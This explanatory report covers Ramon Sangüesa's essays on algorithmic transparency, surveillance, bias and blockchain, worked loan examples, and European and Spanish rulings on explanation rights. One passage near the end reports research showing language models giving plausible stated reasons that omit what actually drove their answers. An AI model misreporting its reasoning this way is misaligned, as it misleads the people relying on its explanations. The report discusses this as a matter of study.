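# Ramon Sangüesa's public commentary on responsible AI in Spanish and Catalan

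## Who is Ramon Sangüesa, and where has he written and spoken about AI?

Ramon Sangüesa (Barcelona, 1961) is a Catalan computer scientist with a doctorate in artificial intelligence. He has spent much of his career at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), the technical university in Barcelona, and has directed research at Elisava, a design and engineering school there. He also writes and speaks for a general public about who collects data, who decides what to do with them, and what say citizens have. These questions now usually fall under responsible AI, a loose term for efforts to build and govern automated systems so that they treat people fairly and someone answers for their effects. His main text on the subject is a 2018 essay on algorithmic transparency, by which he means the ability to find out which data are used, how, by whom and why, and how they lead to decisions.

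He has written little about AI for the public. Only three of the texts discussed here deal with it directly, all from 2018 and 2019. He has also written a few articles and given a series of talks on related subjects, such as museums, citizen laboratories and connected objects.

### Career

The fullest account of Sangüesa's early career is his own undated *Curriculum Vitae*. He apparently wrote it between late 2010 and mid-2011, since he gives September 2010 as the end of one job and announces an article for June 2011. He took his first degree in computing at UPC in 1989, taught at universities in Lleida and Tarragona in the early 1990s, and joined the UPC staff in 1994. In 1997 he completed a doctorate there and a master's in science communication at Pompeu Fabra University. He became a tenured associate professor at UPC in 2000 and still held that post when he wrote the CV. From 2000 to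 2006 he was also vice-dean for innovation and industrial relations at its computing school.

His research in those years was technical. Around the time of the doctorate he worked on methods for learning causal networks from data, which show which variables in a data set influence which others. In the early 2000s, with Josep M. Pujol and Jordi Delgado, he designed algorithms that rank the members of a network by reputation, using the pattern of links between them. He also developed data-mining algorithms for drug discovery under contract and co-wrote an introduction to data mining in Catalan. In his essays he criticises personalised search and the mass analysis of data, among other things, and he had built related systems himself.

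Sangüesa writes that the work of Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer, "made me shift my focus slowly from technology to organization and design". He began to study how people collaborate and innovate by using simulations in which many software agents interact, and that led him to economists, sociologists and designers.

His career moved in the same direction. From 1999 to 2006 he coordinated applications at the i2Cat Foundation, a Catalan internet research centre that he helped to found. He was then one of the three founders of Citilab, a centre in the Barcelona area that tries to involve citizens in research and innovation, and directed its innovation work from October 2007 to September 2010. He was a visiting scholar at Columbia University's Center on Organizational Innovation, part of the sociology department, from 2007 to 2009, and remained affiliated with it afterwards.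 In 2008 he became a senior fellow of the Strategic Innovation Lab at OCAD, the Ontario College of Art and Design in Toronto.

Evidence for the following decade is thinner and comes mostly from author biographies. The Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB), a public cultural centre, introduces him in *Ramon Sangüesa*, dated 20 October 2015, as founder and director of equipocafeína, a platform for research and communication. At that time he also coordinated the Data Transparency Lab, a consortium for research on how companies and others use personal data. By January 2019 Barcelona Metròpolis, the city council's magazine, was describing him as director of equipocafeína and chief of research in technology and design at Elisava.

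### The technology he writes about

Sangüesa and Ariel Guersenzvaig, a design theorist at Elisava, explained the basic technology for non-specialists in their 2019 essay *AI as a Design Material*. They use the example of a system that recognises dogs in pictures, a feature that recent phones use to gather their owners' dog photos in one album.

An algorithm is a defined procedure that turns input data into an output. Here the input is a photo and the output is a label, "dog" or "not dog". An algorithm doesn't have to be clever. Long division is one, and so is a table of points that a bank clerk adds up before approving a loan.

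Programmers first tried to write a procedure for recognizing dogs by hand. They specified in advance that a dog has zero to four legs, zero to two ears of any size, fur and a nose. According to Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig, this never quite worked because the world is too complex to describe beforehand. The expert systems of the 1980s, which stored the knowledge of human specialists, had a similar weakness. They were expensive to build, learned new things with great difficulty and could fail abruptly when circumstances changed.

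In machine learning, developers fit a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. They feed in millions of dog pictures, each coded as a string of numbers, and the learning algorithm searches for numerical patterns that the pictures share. The fitted model then uses those patterns to estimate whether a new photo contains a dog. People still have to label which pictures show dogs, choose a suitable method, and test and adjust the system before release. This is called supervised learning because people supply the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the system groups things without being given categories in advance, and in reinforcement learning, it gets better at a task through its own attempts.

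A neural network is one kind of model that machine learning can produce. A black-and-white photo 200 dots wide and 200 high gives it 40,000 numbers, one for each dot's brightness. The network passes these through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes a result to the next layer, until the last layer gives a score for "dog". The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, the program compares each score with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough photos, the scores become good. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

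Machine learning often produces a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose workings nobody can follow. Suppose a phone puts a photo of a sheep in the dog album. An engineer can print out every weight in the network and still not know which features of the sheep led to the mistake, because the weights aren't labelled "ear" or "fur". In 2019 Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig saw no straightforward way to look into an AI model and make it fully predictable. They added that a machine-learning system can identify a dog without any real understanding of what a dog is. This second claim would be harder to defend so flatly about current models, which can describe a photo and answer questions about it.

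### Articles and talks

Sangüesa's earliest public pieces have little to do with AI. In 1997 he wrote in Spanish about museums and the internet for *Quark*, a science communication journal. His article in Catalan on "labs" and the democratisation of technological culture was due in an ethnology journal in June 2011. By then he was a familiar speaker at the CCCB, where he had co-organised workshops on the participatory web for cultural institutions in spring 2010.

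Most of his talks there belong to a series on research and innovation in culture. One with a firm date is a 2012 debate for CCCB's *I+C+i. Research and innovation in the cultural sphere*, where he debated with Laura Forlano, Inés Garriga and Antoni Nicolau Martí whether Barcelona would become a "city lab", and how a city could include its citizens in such a change. Other sessions in the series covered exhibitions, Citilab as a model, and co-creation, which means designing something with the people who will use it or be affected by it.

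The CCCB also lists Sangüesa as a participant in "From Google X to the Algorithm for Happiness", a title that sounds closer to AI than the others on its list. The event was a conversation with Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. The entry doesn't give a date or Sangüesa's role. He may have interviewed Gawdat or only introduced him, and the listing is not evidence of his own opinions.

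His articles for a general readership appeared mainly in CCCB Lab, the centre's online magazine, which publishes in Catalan, Spanish and English. Two pieces are undated. "Flaubertian Definition", written with Ferran Esteve, is about the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects with sensors and a connection. CCCB Lab presents it as variations on one definition, from the viewpoints of objects, corporations, administrations and citizens. The other is an interview with Sharon Macdonald, an anthropologist who studies museums. CCCB Lab summarises its theme as what museums hold and who decides what to preserve.

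In the summer of 2016, Sangüesa published "Is Lab All There Is?", about the fashion for laboratories of citizen innovation. He told the reader to take a deep breath, then gave a long list of them, from Barcelona Lab to GovLab. He mocked himself as well, writing of the Citilab years, "We were very Californian back then," and recalled how many projects promised a community that never turned up. He wanted to keep the open, inclusive side of the labs and thought the kitchen might be a better metaphor, but he suspected that the word would catch on and let the "Californian ideology" back in, noting that Google X already had a design "kitchen".

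AI first comes up two years later, in CCCB Lab's *The 4.0 Revolution and its Tunes*. The article must date from about mid-2018, because Sangüesa had consulted one of its sources on 25 May and a reader commented on 17 July. It is about Industry 4.0, the plan to link factories, warehouses and suppliers through data. Sangüesa traces the slogan from a German research committee, which presented its programme to Angela Merkel in 2011, to Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum. He finds it somewhat new that, in Schwab's version, software agents would make decisions at points in the production chain where people used to be in charge. He distrusts the accompanying promises of growth because he had heard them before about the early web.

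*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic transparency*, the most important text for understanding his views on AI, is from the same year. *BiD*, a journal of library and information science at the University of Barcelona, published it in issue 41 in Catalan, Spanish and English. Sangüesa signed it as a member of DESISLAB, Elisava's social innovation laboratory. The essay is about 1,500 words long, and its subtitle, "it's complicated", reflects its argument that transparency requires access to data and code, but that much remains to be done once people have that access. He consulted his latest web source on 20 June 2018, so he cannot have finished the essay before then.

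*Barcelona Metròpolis* also publishes in the three languages. Under *Our authors*, the magazine lists one article by him, on blockchain, a type of ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no central institution has to. He opens with the hopes of blockchain enthusiasts, who expect a new infrastructure to change relations between small and large players. The accompanying biography is from January 2019, but the article may be older.

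The last item is the design essay with Guersenzvaig. It introduces Elisava's *Temes de Disseny #35* (2019), an issue on AI and design that the two men guest-edited. They wrote it in English, and the journal's site also has a Catalan abstract, titled *La intel·ligència artificial com a material de disseny*. They argue that plywood and aluminium are predictable because they obey physical laws, while a material that learns will develop in ways a designer can hardly plan. They therefore ask what sort of agency such a system has. In the weaker sense an artificial agent pursues goals on behalf of somebody else, and in the stronger sense it pursues its own. They wrote for designers and researchers, so the essay is less of a public intervention than the *BiD* piece, and its opinions are Guersenzvaig's as well as Sangüesa's. CLOT Magazine's *Publication* (2020), a notice dated 15 February, brought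 the issue to readers interested in art and technology.

### Since 2019

A few web searches in Catalan and Spanish found no interview, article or talk by Sangüesa on AI from after 2019. The searches did not cover newspaper archives, so they could easily have missed an interview in the Catalan press.

His present post is uncertain too. The biography printed with the design essay he wrote with Guersenzvaig lists him as a professor at UPC who previously worked at Elisava. This seems to conflict with the January 2019 note in *Barcelona Metròpolis*, unless he left Elisava later that year or the magazine was out of date. The same biography credits him with founding MyData Hub Barcelona, part of an international network that promotes people's control over their personal data. His UPC home page lists him as an associate professor, but it is undated and could be many years old. Most recently, he appears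 on the editorial board of Elisava's *Temes de Disseny #41* (2025), which suggests a continuing tie with the school's journal but doesn't show where he works. His most recent dated job is the 2019 UPC professorship.

His known views on AI date from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. He mostly had in mind systems that score, rank, classify or recommend, though the design essay briefly mentions programs that generate new things from data. Much of what he wrote may also apply to chatbots and to software agents that work for hours unsupervised, but that is the reader's inference.

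Sangüesa has also changed his mind before, or at least his tone, which is a further reason for caution. Around 2011 he was confident that people "really need, want and enjoy building together", and planned new platforms on that belief. By 2016 he was making fun of prototypes built from wire and plasticine. In 2018, after describing a new project for shared digital manufacturing in cities that he was taking part in, he asked in CCCB Lab, "Can we avoid another new innocence?"

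## What does he say data and algorithms do to society?

Sangüesa writes about power in the first half of his *BiD* essay before turning to transparency. He argues that companies and governments collect data about people because it brings them money or political influence, and that they have gone from studying people's behavior to steering it.

### From studying behaviour to guiding it

Sangüesa starts from an economy in which raw data is worthless until algorithms turn it into something useful. Following Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", he says this economy depends on automated surveillance. In his account of how it developed, the internet connected computers, the web brought their contents together, "big data" let organisations cross-reference records of every kind, and the Internet of Things gave them new ways to capture data. By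 2018 programs were also analysing the data and making decisions on their own.

Sangüesa says organisations first wanted to understand what their records showed, and then to predict what people would do next. Finally, they began to use what they had learned from their models about millions of people to guide those people's behaviour. He adds that all three uses of data continue today and depend on one another.

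He names recommender systems as an example but doesn't work through one. Suppose Ana subscribes to a film service that records what she watches, where she stops and how many stars she gives. The company's analysts first use the records to describe their audience, which changes nothing for Ana at this stage. They find that she and thousands of others watch crime films late on weekdays and rarely finish a musical.

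Next, the service estimates how Ana would rate a thriller she hasn't seen. A simple method is to find subscribers with similar tastes and average their ratings of the film, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose the similarity between past ratings is 0.9 for Ana and Berta, and 0.3 for Ana and Carles. Berta gave the thriller five stars and Carles gave it one. The estimate for Ana is (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.3), or four stars. Commercial systems use much larger models, but they also produce a score for each film.

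The service then acts on the score by putting the thriller at the top of Ana's screen and starting it when her last film ends, and she watches it. Her viewing goes back into the records, so the next analysis partly measures what the service chose to show her. According to Anaya Multimedia's *El algoritmo y yo*, a Spanish guide to algorithms, the usual result is that people who watch a lot of films they like get recommendations for similar ones. Viewers can counter this a little by rating the suggestions or filling in their profile by hand.

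Guidance is much harder to prove than prediction. If Ana would have found the thriller anyway, the service predicted her choice without changing it. To tell the difference, the company would have to hide the recommendation from a random group of subscribers and see what they watched instead. Sangüesa cites no such experiment. His source for the claim that this amounts to "shaping individual behaviour at planetary scale" is a 2006 conference talk by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, given when Netflix was still a DVD-by-mail service.

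### Search, elections and national plans

Sangüesa says search engines have a similar function because they personalise results. He thinks people have lost some of their broad access to culture and that a few dominant cultural identities have become entrenched instead. As evidence, he writes that over 80% of searches go through US portals, but he gives no source. The figure is plausible, since Google alone handled most searches in most countries outside China and Russia. But it only shows which companies rank the results. A reader in Girona can use an American search engine to find Catalan newspapers. Personalisation also complicates his argument, because showing people different results could fragment a common culture as easily as make it uniform.

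His example of political manipulation is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It had used a personality quiz to obtain data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom didn't know. The scandal broke in March 2018, a few months before Sangüesa finished the essay. He cites an article about Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who had shown that Facebook "likes" reveal a good deal about personality. Sangüesa dates the article 2018, but its web address contains the date 3 December 2016, so it can't be a source for the 2018 revelations.

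Later evidence supports him on the misuse of data but much less on manipulation. In October 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament on her office's long investigation of Cambridge Analytica. Her staff found that the company used mostly standard commercial methods, and they saw signs that some people inside it doubted its claims. They did not find that it had played a significant part in the Brexit referendum. There is still no good evidence that the company's profiles changed many votes.

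Sangüesa's reference list contains a stronger example that he never uses in the text. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues worked with Facebook to show some 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they already had. Smaller random groups saw a plainer message or none. Using public voting records, the researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly among friends of the people who saw it. This controlled experiment is evidence of guidance on a very large scale, but the reminder directly raised each recipient's chance of voting by less than half a percentage point, and it encouraged people to vote without favouring a party.

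He also writes that less than sixty years earlier, countries competed over their capacity to create scientific knowledge, and that they now compete to automate it. He cites national AI plans from the United States (2016), China (2017) and France (2018), along with "AI Nationalism", an essay by the British investor Ian Hogarth. The documents show that governments saw AI as a source of national power, but not whether it would give them that power.

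### Bias, and whom it reaches first

Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency of an automated system to treat some groups worse than others without good reason. Sangüesa considers it increasingly clear that data and algorithms spread such treatment, and writes that AI-guided decisions have so far harmed the most vulnerable groups most. For both claims he relies on *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, but he doesn't describe any of her cases.

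One of them is from Indiana, which set out in 2006 to automate and privatise its decisions about who could get welfare, under a contract with IBM. The new computer system treated any mistake in an application as a "failure to cooperate". According to Macmillan's summary of *Automating Inequality*, the state denied one million applications for healthcare, food stamps and cash benefits in three years.

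Omega Young was one of the people who lost their benefits. In the autumn of 2008 she received a notice to recertify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She had ovarian cancer and couldn't make the appointment, so she called her local office to say she was in hospital. The state cut off her Medicaid anyway, for failure to cooperate. As Eubanks recounts in NPR's *Automating Inequality* (2018), Young could no longer afford her medication or her rent, and she lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal.

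Indiana later ended the contract, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. One reason, according to Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality*, was that the state's rate of wrongful denials had tripled.

The case is strong evidence that automation can seriously harm poor people, but weaker evidence about AI, because treating a missed appointment as a refusal doesn't require machine learning. Eubanks's Pittsburgh case is closer to what Sangüesa had in mind. Since 2016 Allegheny County, which includes the city, has used a statistical model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The model estimates the risk that a child will end up in foster care within two years. In *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), Eubanks sits beside a call screener, looking at the records of two families, both poor and white.

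Eubanks says a quarter of the model's variables directly measure poverty, and NCCPR (2019), a child welfare campaign group, repeats that count. Another quarter measure contact with the child welfare and juvenile justice systems. A mother who asks for food stamps therefore adds to her record, while one who can pay for help privately may have no record at all. Eubanks says the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The model also predicts foster care placement, which is a decision officials make. If they have removed children from poor families too readily in the past, the model will learn to predict more such removals.

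The county has a reasonable defence. In NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle*, Erin Dalton, the director of its human services department, objects to asking workers to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Workers can override the tool's score. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a later audit, notes that the tool also plays no part in screening allegations of abuse or severe neglect, because the agency must investigate those anyway. But Eubanks (2018) had already pointed to a press report that screeners would get less freedom to override the score, and asked the county to publish more about its errors. Judging whether the model made things worse would also require comparing it with screeners working without it, who have prejudices of their own.

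Eubanks's book gives less support than Sangüesa suggests for his claim that the vulnerable are harmed first. She chose three American programmes for poor or homeless people, so the people they harmed were poor. She shows how the harm happens, but to show that poor people suffer more than others from automated decisions in general, she would also have needed cases from banking, insurance or hiring.

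### AI as a risk technology

Sangüesa calls AI a "risk technology", an idea from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. In *Risk Society* (1986), Beck argued that disputes in rich countries were shifting from how to share wealth to who would bear the dangers that industry produced, such as radiation and chemical pollution. People can't see or smell many of these dangers, so they have to rely on experts to learn that they exist. Sangüesa defines a risk technology as one that affects a whole society and whose dangers fall unevenly on its members.

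Indiana is a good example of this. A bad rule in a statewide system affects every applicant at once, not only the people in one careless caseworker's files. Better-off residents may never notice, because they don't apply.

Beck was less consistent about how unevenly risks fall. He wrote that they gather at the bottom of society, but also that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", since factory owners breathe the same air as everyone else. Sangüesa uses only the first idea. It seems right for welfare software, but search engines and recommender systems reach rich and poor alike, so smog may be the better comparison for them.

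In 2018 he thought people had barely begun to see AI in this way. He saw the spread of AI ethics committees as a possible sign of change, because biology had gone through something similar with bioethics.

### Who owns the machinery

His magazine articles deal more with ownership. The lightest is the piece on the Internet of Things that he wrote with Ferran Esteve. It appeared in CCCB Lab's *The Internet of Things*, a dossier set up as a game in which the editors asked contributors for short, humorous visions of connected objects. Still, the separate viewpoints in their definition fit his wider concern. A fridge that reports its contents to a company is convenient for its owner, but it also gives the company data.

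In his CCCB Lab article, Sangüesa reads Germany's Industry 4.0 plan as the way a country good at manufacturing defended itself against American digital giants. He also tells a story, which he warns may be half invented, that Merkel liked the plan but asked for the word "revolution" to be removed from its original name, "Industrial Revolution 4.0".

The earlier promises of Web 2.0, with its sites built on what users contributed, had made him wary. "We were all going to build a commons", he recalls, but people ended up as unpaid producers for somebody else. He still sees a possible alternative in small workshops around a city, where residents could use digital machines to make their own food, clothing and other goods. Artisans and hobbyists would share the equipment and develop local supply chains. But he admits that they would depend on technologies that the economic giants had created and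 were already using.

Something like this happened in the spring of 2020, when volunteers across Spain 3D-printed protective visors for hospitals that had run short. It showed that small producers could organise quickly, but they were unpaid and working in an emergency, which is very different from the new urban economy he was hoping for.

In *How to turn the creative market around block by block*, published in Barcelona Metròpolis, Sangüesa looks at what blockchain might do for artists. He cites a paper from late 2018, so the article probably appeared in issue 110, in January 2019. He concludes that blockchain proves authorship and ownership and stops unauthorised copying, because the members of the network check each sale together and nobody can alter the record afterwards. That goes too far, because the ledger can show who registered a drawing first but not who drew it, and anyone can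 still copy the file.

He found that some artists wanted an economy outside the usual market. CreativeChain, a platform presented in Barcelona, let them register collective works and share the payment. Others just wanted buyers, like one artist who had earned more this way than in forty years of selling art. Sangüesa had heard similar hopes about the early internet, before a few companies came to dominate it. He doubted that blockchains were as decentralised as people thought, because large operators had so much influence. He also saw that a permanent record conflicts with the European right to have personal data deleted, and he worried about energy use.

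Events since then have supported much of his caution. In 2021 buyers rushed into NFTs, blockchain tokens that record the ownership of a digital item, and Christie's sold a collage by the artist Beeple for $69 million. The market collapsed the following year. OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, reported in January 2022 that more than 80% of the items made with its free tool were plagiarised, fake or spam. The evidence on energy is mixed. He cited a forecast that Bitcoin alone could push global warming above 2°C, but other researchers called it implausible in 2019, in the journal that had published it. Ethereum, the network behind most NFTs, cut its electricity use by over 99% in 2022 by changing how it checks transactions, while Bitcoin kept the old method.

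Barcelona also tried to give residents control over their data through DECODE, a public project with European funding that Sangüesa doesn't discuss in these articles. It was meant to let residents share data about themselves without exposing everything they did. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler praised it in Barcelona Metròpolis' *Ciutat digital* (2019), although he thought purely technical attempts at decentralisation had worked only in part. According to ITU's *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, some of DECODE's features weren't ready in time for the pilot. The project had more effect on the city's contracts, influencing "data sovereignty" clauses that became a reference for other cities.

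## Why does he say that opening the data and the code is not enough?

People who worry about this concentration of power disagree about remedies, but Sangüesa thinks they all demand transparency. He uses "algorithmic transparency" to cover both the data and the decisions based on them. He wants it for the people whose lives those decisions affect, such as applicants for a grant or a loan, or people whom a recognition system has labelled suspected terrorists.

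He finished the essay a few weeks after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, began to apply in May 2018. He finds such rules commendable but "only a first, tentative step". Campaigners usually ask for the code as well as the data. Sangüesa agrees that they need the code, but says somebody must also understand it, work out why a trained system behaved as it did, explain that to the person affected, and justify the decision.

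### A refused loan, step by step

Sangüesa mentions a refused loan but doesn't work through the example. Suppose a bank refuses to lend €5,000 to Núria, a nurse (all figures here are invented). The bank's program gives 2 points for every €100 of monthly income and 1 point for every three months in the current job. It subtracts 1 point for every €100 of debt and adds 10 for an address in certain districts. Applicants need 40 points. Núria earns €1,600 a month, has been in her job for two years, owes €600 and lives outside those districts, so she scores 32 + 8 − 6 + 0 = 34.

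At first she knows only that the bank refused her the loan. The bank then shows her the data it used: her income, time in the job, debts and address. She can now check for mistakes, which is worth doing because she should have got the loan if she had already paid off the €600. But she still doesn't know how the bank combined the four facts or which of them counted against her. Sangüesa treats these as separate questions.

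Next, the bank gives her the code. Núria can't read it, and a friend who is a professional programmer may struggle too. The scoring rule takes up a few lines among tens of thousands, and the district bonus appears as "adj_3", with no note of who added it or why. According to Sangüesa, "opened" code often remains a black box even to experts. Programmers don't always write down their reasons, and those who take over the code work under pressure and would rather not change what they don't understand.

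In support, he writes that 95% of normal software code is never executed, but he gives no source. The figure would depend heavily on what one counts. A program may load a large library and use only three of its functions, and code for handling a rare error does not run until the error occurs. His argument requires only that old, undocumented code makes programs hard to read, which few programmers would dispute.

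Suppose the friend finds the rule after a week. Núria now knows that she was six points short and that an address in a favoured district would have raised her score to 44. Because a person wrote this rule, she also knows what caused the refusal.

She wouldn't with a neural network. Suppose the bank had trained one on 200,000 old loans, the network puts Núria's risk of not repaying at 11%, and the bank turns down anyone above 8%. The code is short and only multiplies and adds, but the result depends on 5,000 weights that no programmer chose. Núria's friend can repeat the whole calculation, get 11% again and still not know whether Núria's address mattered. Each fact about Núria passes through hundreds of sums, and its effect depends on the other three facts. Sangüesa notes that even the experts who programmed such a system may be unable to explain some of its behaviour.

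An analyst then tests the network and reports that the average applicant has a 6% risk, that Núria's debts add one percentage point and that "the interaction of tenure and district" adds four. Another analyst would understand this, but for Núria the bank might write that people who are new in their jobs and live in her area have repaid less often. She can follow that, but it leaves out her debts, and she may well ask what counts as "new". Sangüesa called this a problem of language and translation. He thought software might eventually produce explanations suited to each person, and cited a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. But he saw a risk that each explanation would need another in simpler language, without end.

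Núria now knows why the bank refused her, but she may still object that she has never missed a payment and that the bank is judging her by her neighbours. Explaining the decision means identifying what caused it, while justifying it means giving ethical, moral or legal reasons why she should accept it. Sangüesa asks whether we would accept that a bank refused a loan because lending would increase its risk, or that an applicant lost a grant because the algorithm favours minorities who have systematically missed out on such funds. Studying the network more closely won't answer either question. He mentions groups that were trying to build fairness into algorithms, including the Data Transparency Lab, which he had coordinated, but says this isn't always possible.

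The distinction between explanation and justification is the most useful part of the essay, though the two are less separate in practice than he suggests. For example, Núria can complain about the district bonus only because somebody found it.

His list is weaker as a guide to what keeps systems secret, because it deals mostly with technical obstacles and barely covers how to obtain the data and code. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), two professors of administrative law, give a fuller account in *La transparencia algorítmica*. They point out that intellectual property and data protection rules can block disclosure, and that public bodies sometimes don't have the information or withhold it so that people can't get round the system.

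### Explaining a decision without opening the model

The steps also don't have to come in order. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In its example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. To find this counterfactual, the lender runs altered versions of the application through the model and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision.

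Finding the smallest change requires a way to compare euros with months. One measure Wachter and colleagues use divides each change by how much that item typically varies among applicants, then adds up the results. Under the points rule, Núria could have made up her six points with €300 more income a month, €600 less debt or another 18 months in her job. If the typical variation is €400 for income, €1,000 for debt and 36 months for time in the job, those changes measure 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5. The last is the smallest, so the bank would tell her she needed another 18 months in her job.

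She gets one sentence that she can understand and perhaps act on, and nobody has to show her the code or interpret the weights. This makes the middle items on Sangüesa's list unnecessary, from access to the code to the workings of the network, and removes most of the translation problem.

Knowing what would have changed a prediction can also reveal a reason to challenge it. Wachter and colleagues tested a model that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an admission test and their race. For two black students, the smallest change that would have given them an average prediction included changing their race to white.

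But a counterfactual can leave out the rule a person would most object to. Núria's letter mentions her job but not the district bonus, so she never learns that the bonus exists. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps if the bank picks them honestly. The smallest change on paper may also be impossible for a particular person. If Núria's contract ends in June, which the bank's database doesn't show, the advice is useless to her. A counterfactual also doesn't justify the decision.

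### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for using interpretable models instead of black boxes when the stakes are high. Developers restrict the form of these models so that people can follow them. One example is a short list of rules that a learning algorithm has found in the data.

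Rudin is especially critical of using a second model to explain the first, which is close to the software Sangüesa was hoping for. If the second model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and Núria can't tell whether hers is one of them. If the second model always agreed, the bank wouldn't need the original. Rudin also criticises the DARPA programme that Sangüesa cites. Its call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate models were the hardest to explain, and she points out that the chart was not based on any data.

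Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model that was about as accurate with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

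A short model also makes it easier to check the data. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

An interpretable model removes two of Sangüesa's obstacles, the unreadable code and the unexplained network, and leaves much less to translate. It would probably suit Núria's bank, because loan applications consist of a few meaningful facts. Rudin finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on such data. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, and today's large language models have no readable equivalent.

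Companies can still keep a simple model secret, and have good reason to, since few customers would pay for three rules they could copy. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it.

A readable model can also be unfair. The first CORELS rule takes only seconds to understand, but it predicts that an 18-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested, and many people would think it wrong for a judge to act on that. This example strongly supports Sangüesa's view that explaining a decision doesn't justify it.

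### Large neural networks in late 2026

Researchers understand large networks better than they did in 2018, but nobody can yet fully explain why one of them gave a particular answer. They can find patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to concepts, and change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic traced part of how one of its models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern for "Texas" became active first and led to "Austin". But the researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only part of the computation. Language models can also write out reasons in plain language, but this doesn't reliably solve the translation problem, because the reasons aren't always the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could follow a misleading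 pattern in the examples they were given, then give a plausible argument that never mentioned it.

### Explanation rights in European law

When Sangüesa wrote, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR created no binding right to an explanation.

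The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court found this explanation insufficient in 2019. She later asked another court, in Vienna, to enforce that decision, and the expert it appointed thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor and a year's worth of scores for comparison.

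The Court of Justice of the European Union put more weight on whether she could understand the answer. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

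Núria could use this right against her bank. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the same court had already read that phrase broadly in 2023. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR also lets people contest many such decisions and ask for a human to step in, so Núria could argue that the refusal was unjustified.

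The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This covers cases where an employee decides with the help of an AI system, provided the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment, and the decision seriously affects the person.

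It isn't clear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, did not change Article 86. But it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that, until then, none of its systems is legally high-risk, so Article 86 does not apply to them.

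### The BOSCO ruling

Spain's most important case on access to code concerns BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable consumers. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's documentation and source code. The national transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results in February 2019, but not the code. Two courts upheld that refusal, in 2021 and 2024. A government expert had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax records or data on disability and gender violence.

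On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned those decisions and ordered the state to give Civio the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). The judges noted that BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds an applicant ineligible, and that applicants can't learn them any other way. This makes errors hard to spot, and because the program is automatic, it repeats them in every similar case. A description of how BOSCO works wasn't enough, because only the code would show whether its instructions match the law. The judges didn't accept that disclosure is always a security risk, and observed that outside scrutiny can make a program safer. They also said that the GDPR's duty to explain a decision differs from a duty to hand over source code. Civio (2025) called the ruling "a giant step towards algorithmic transparency".

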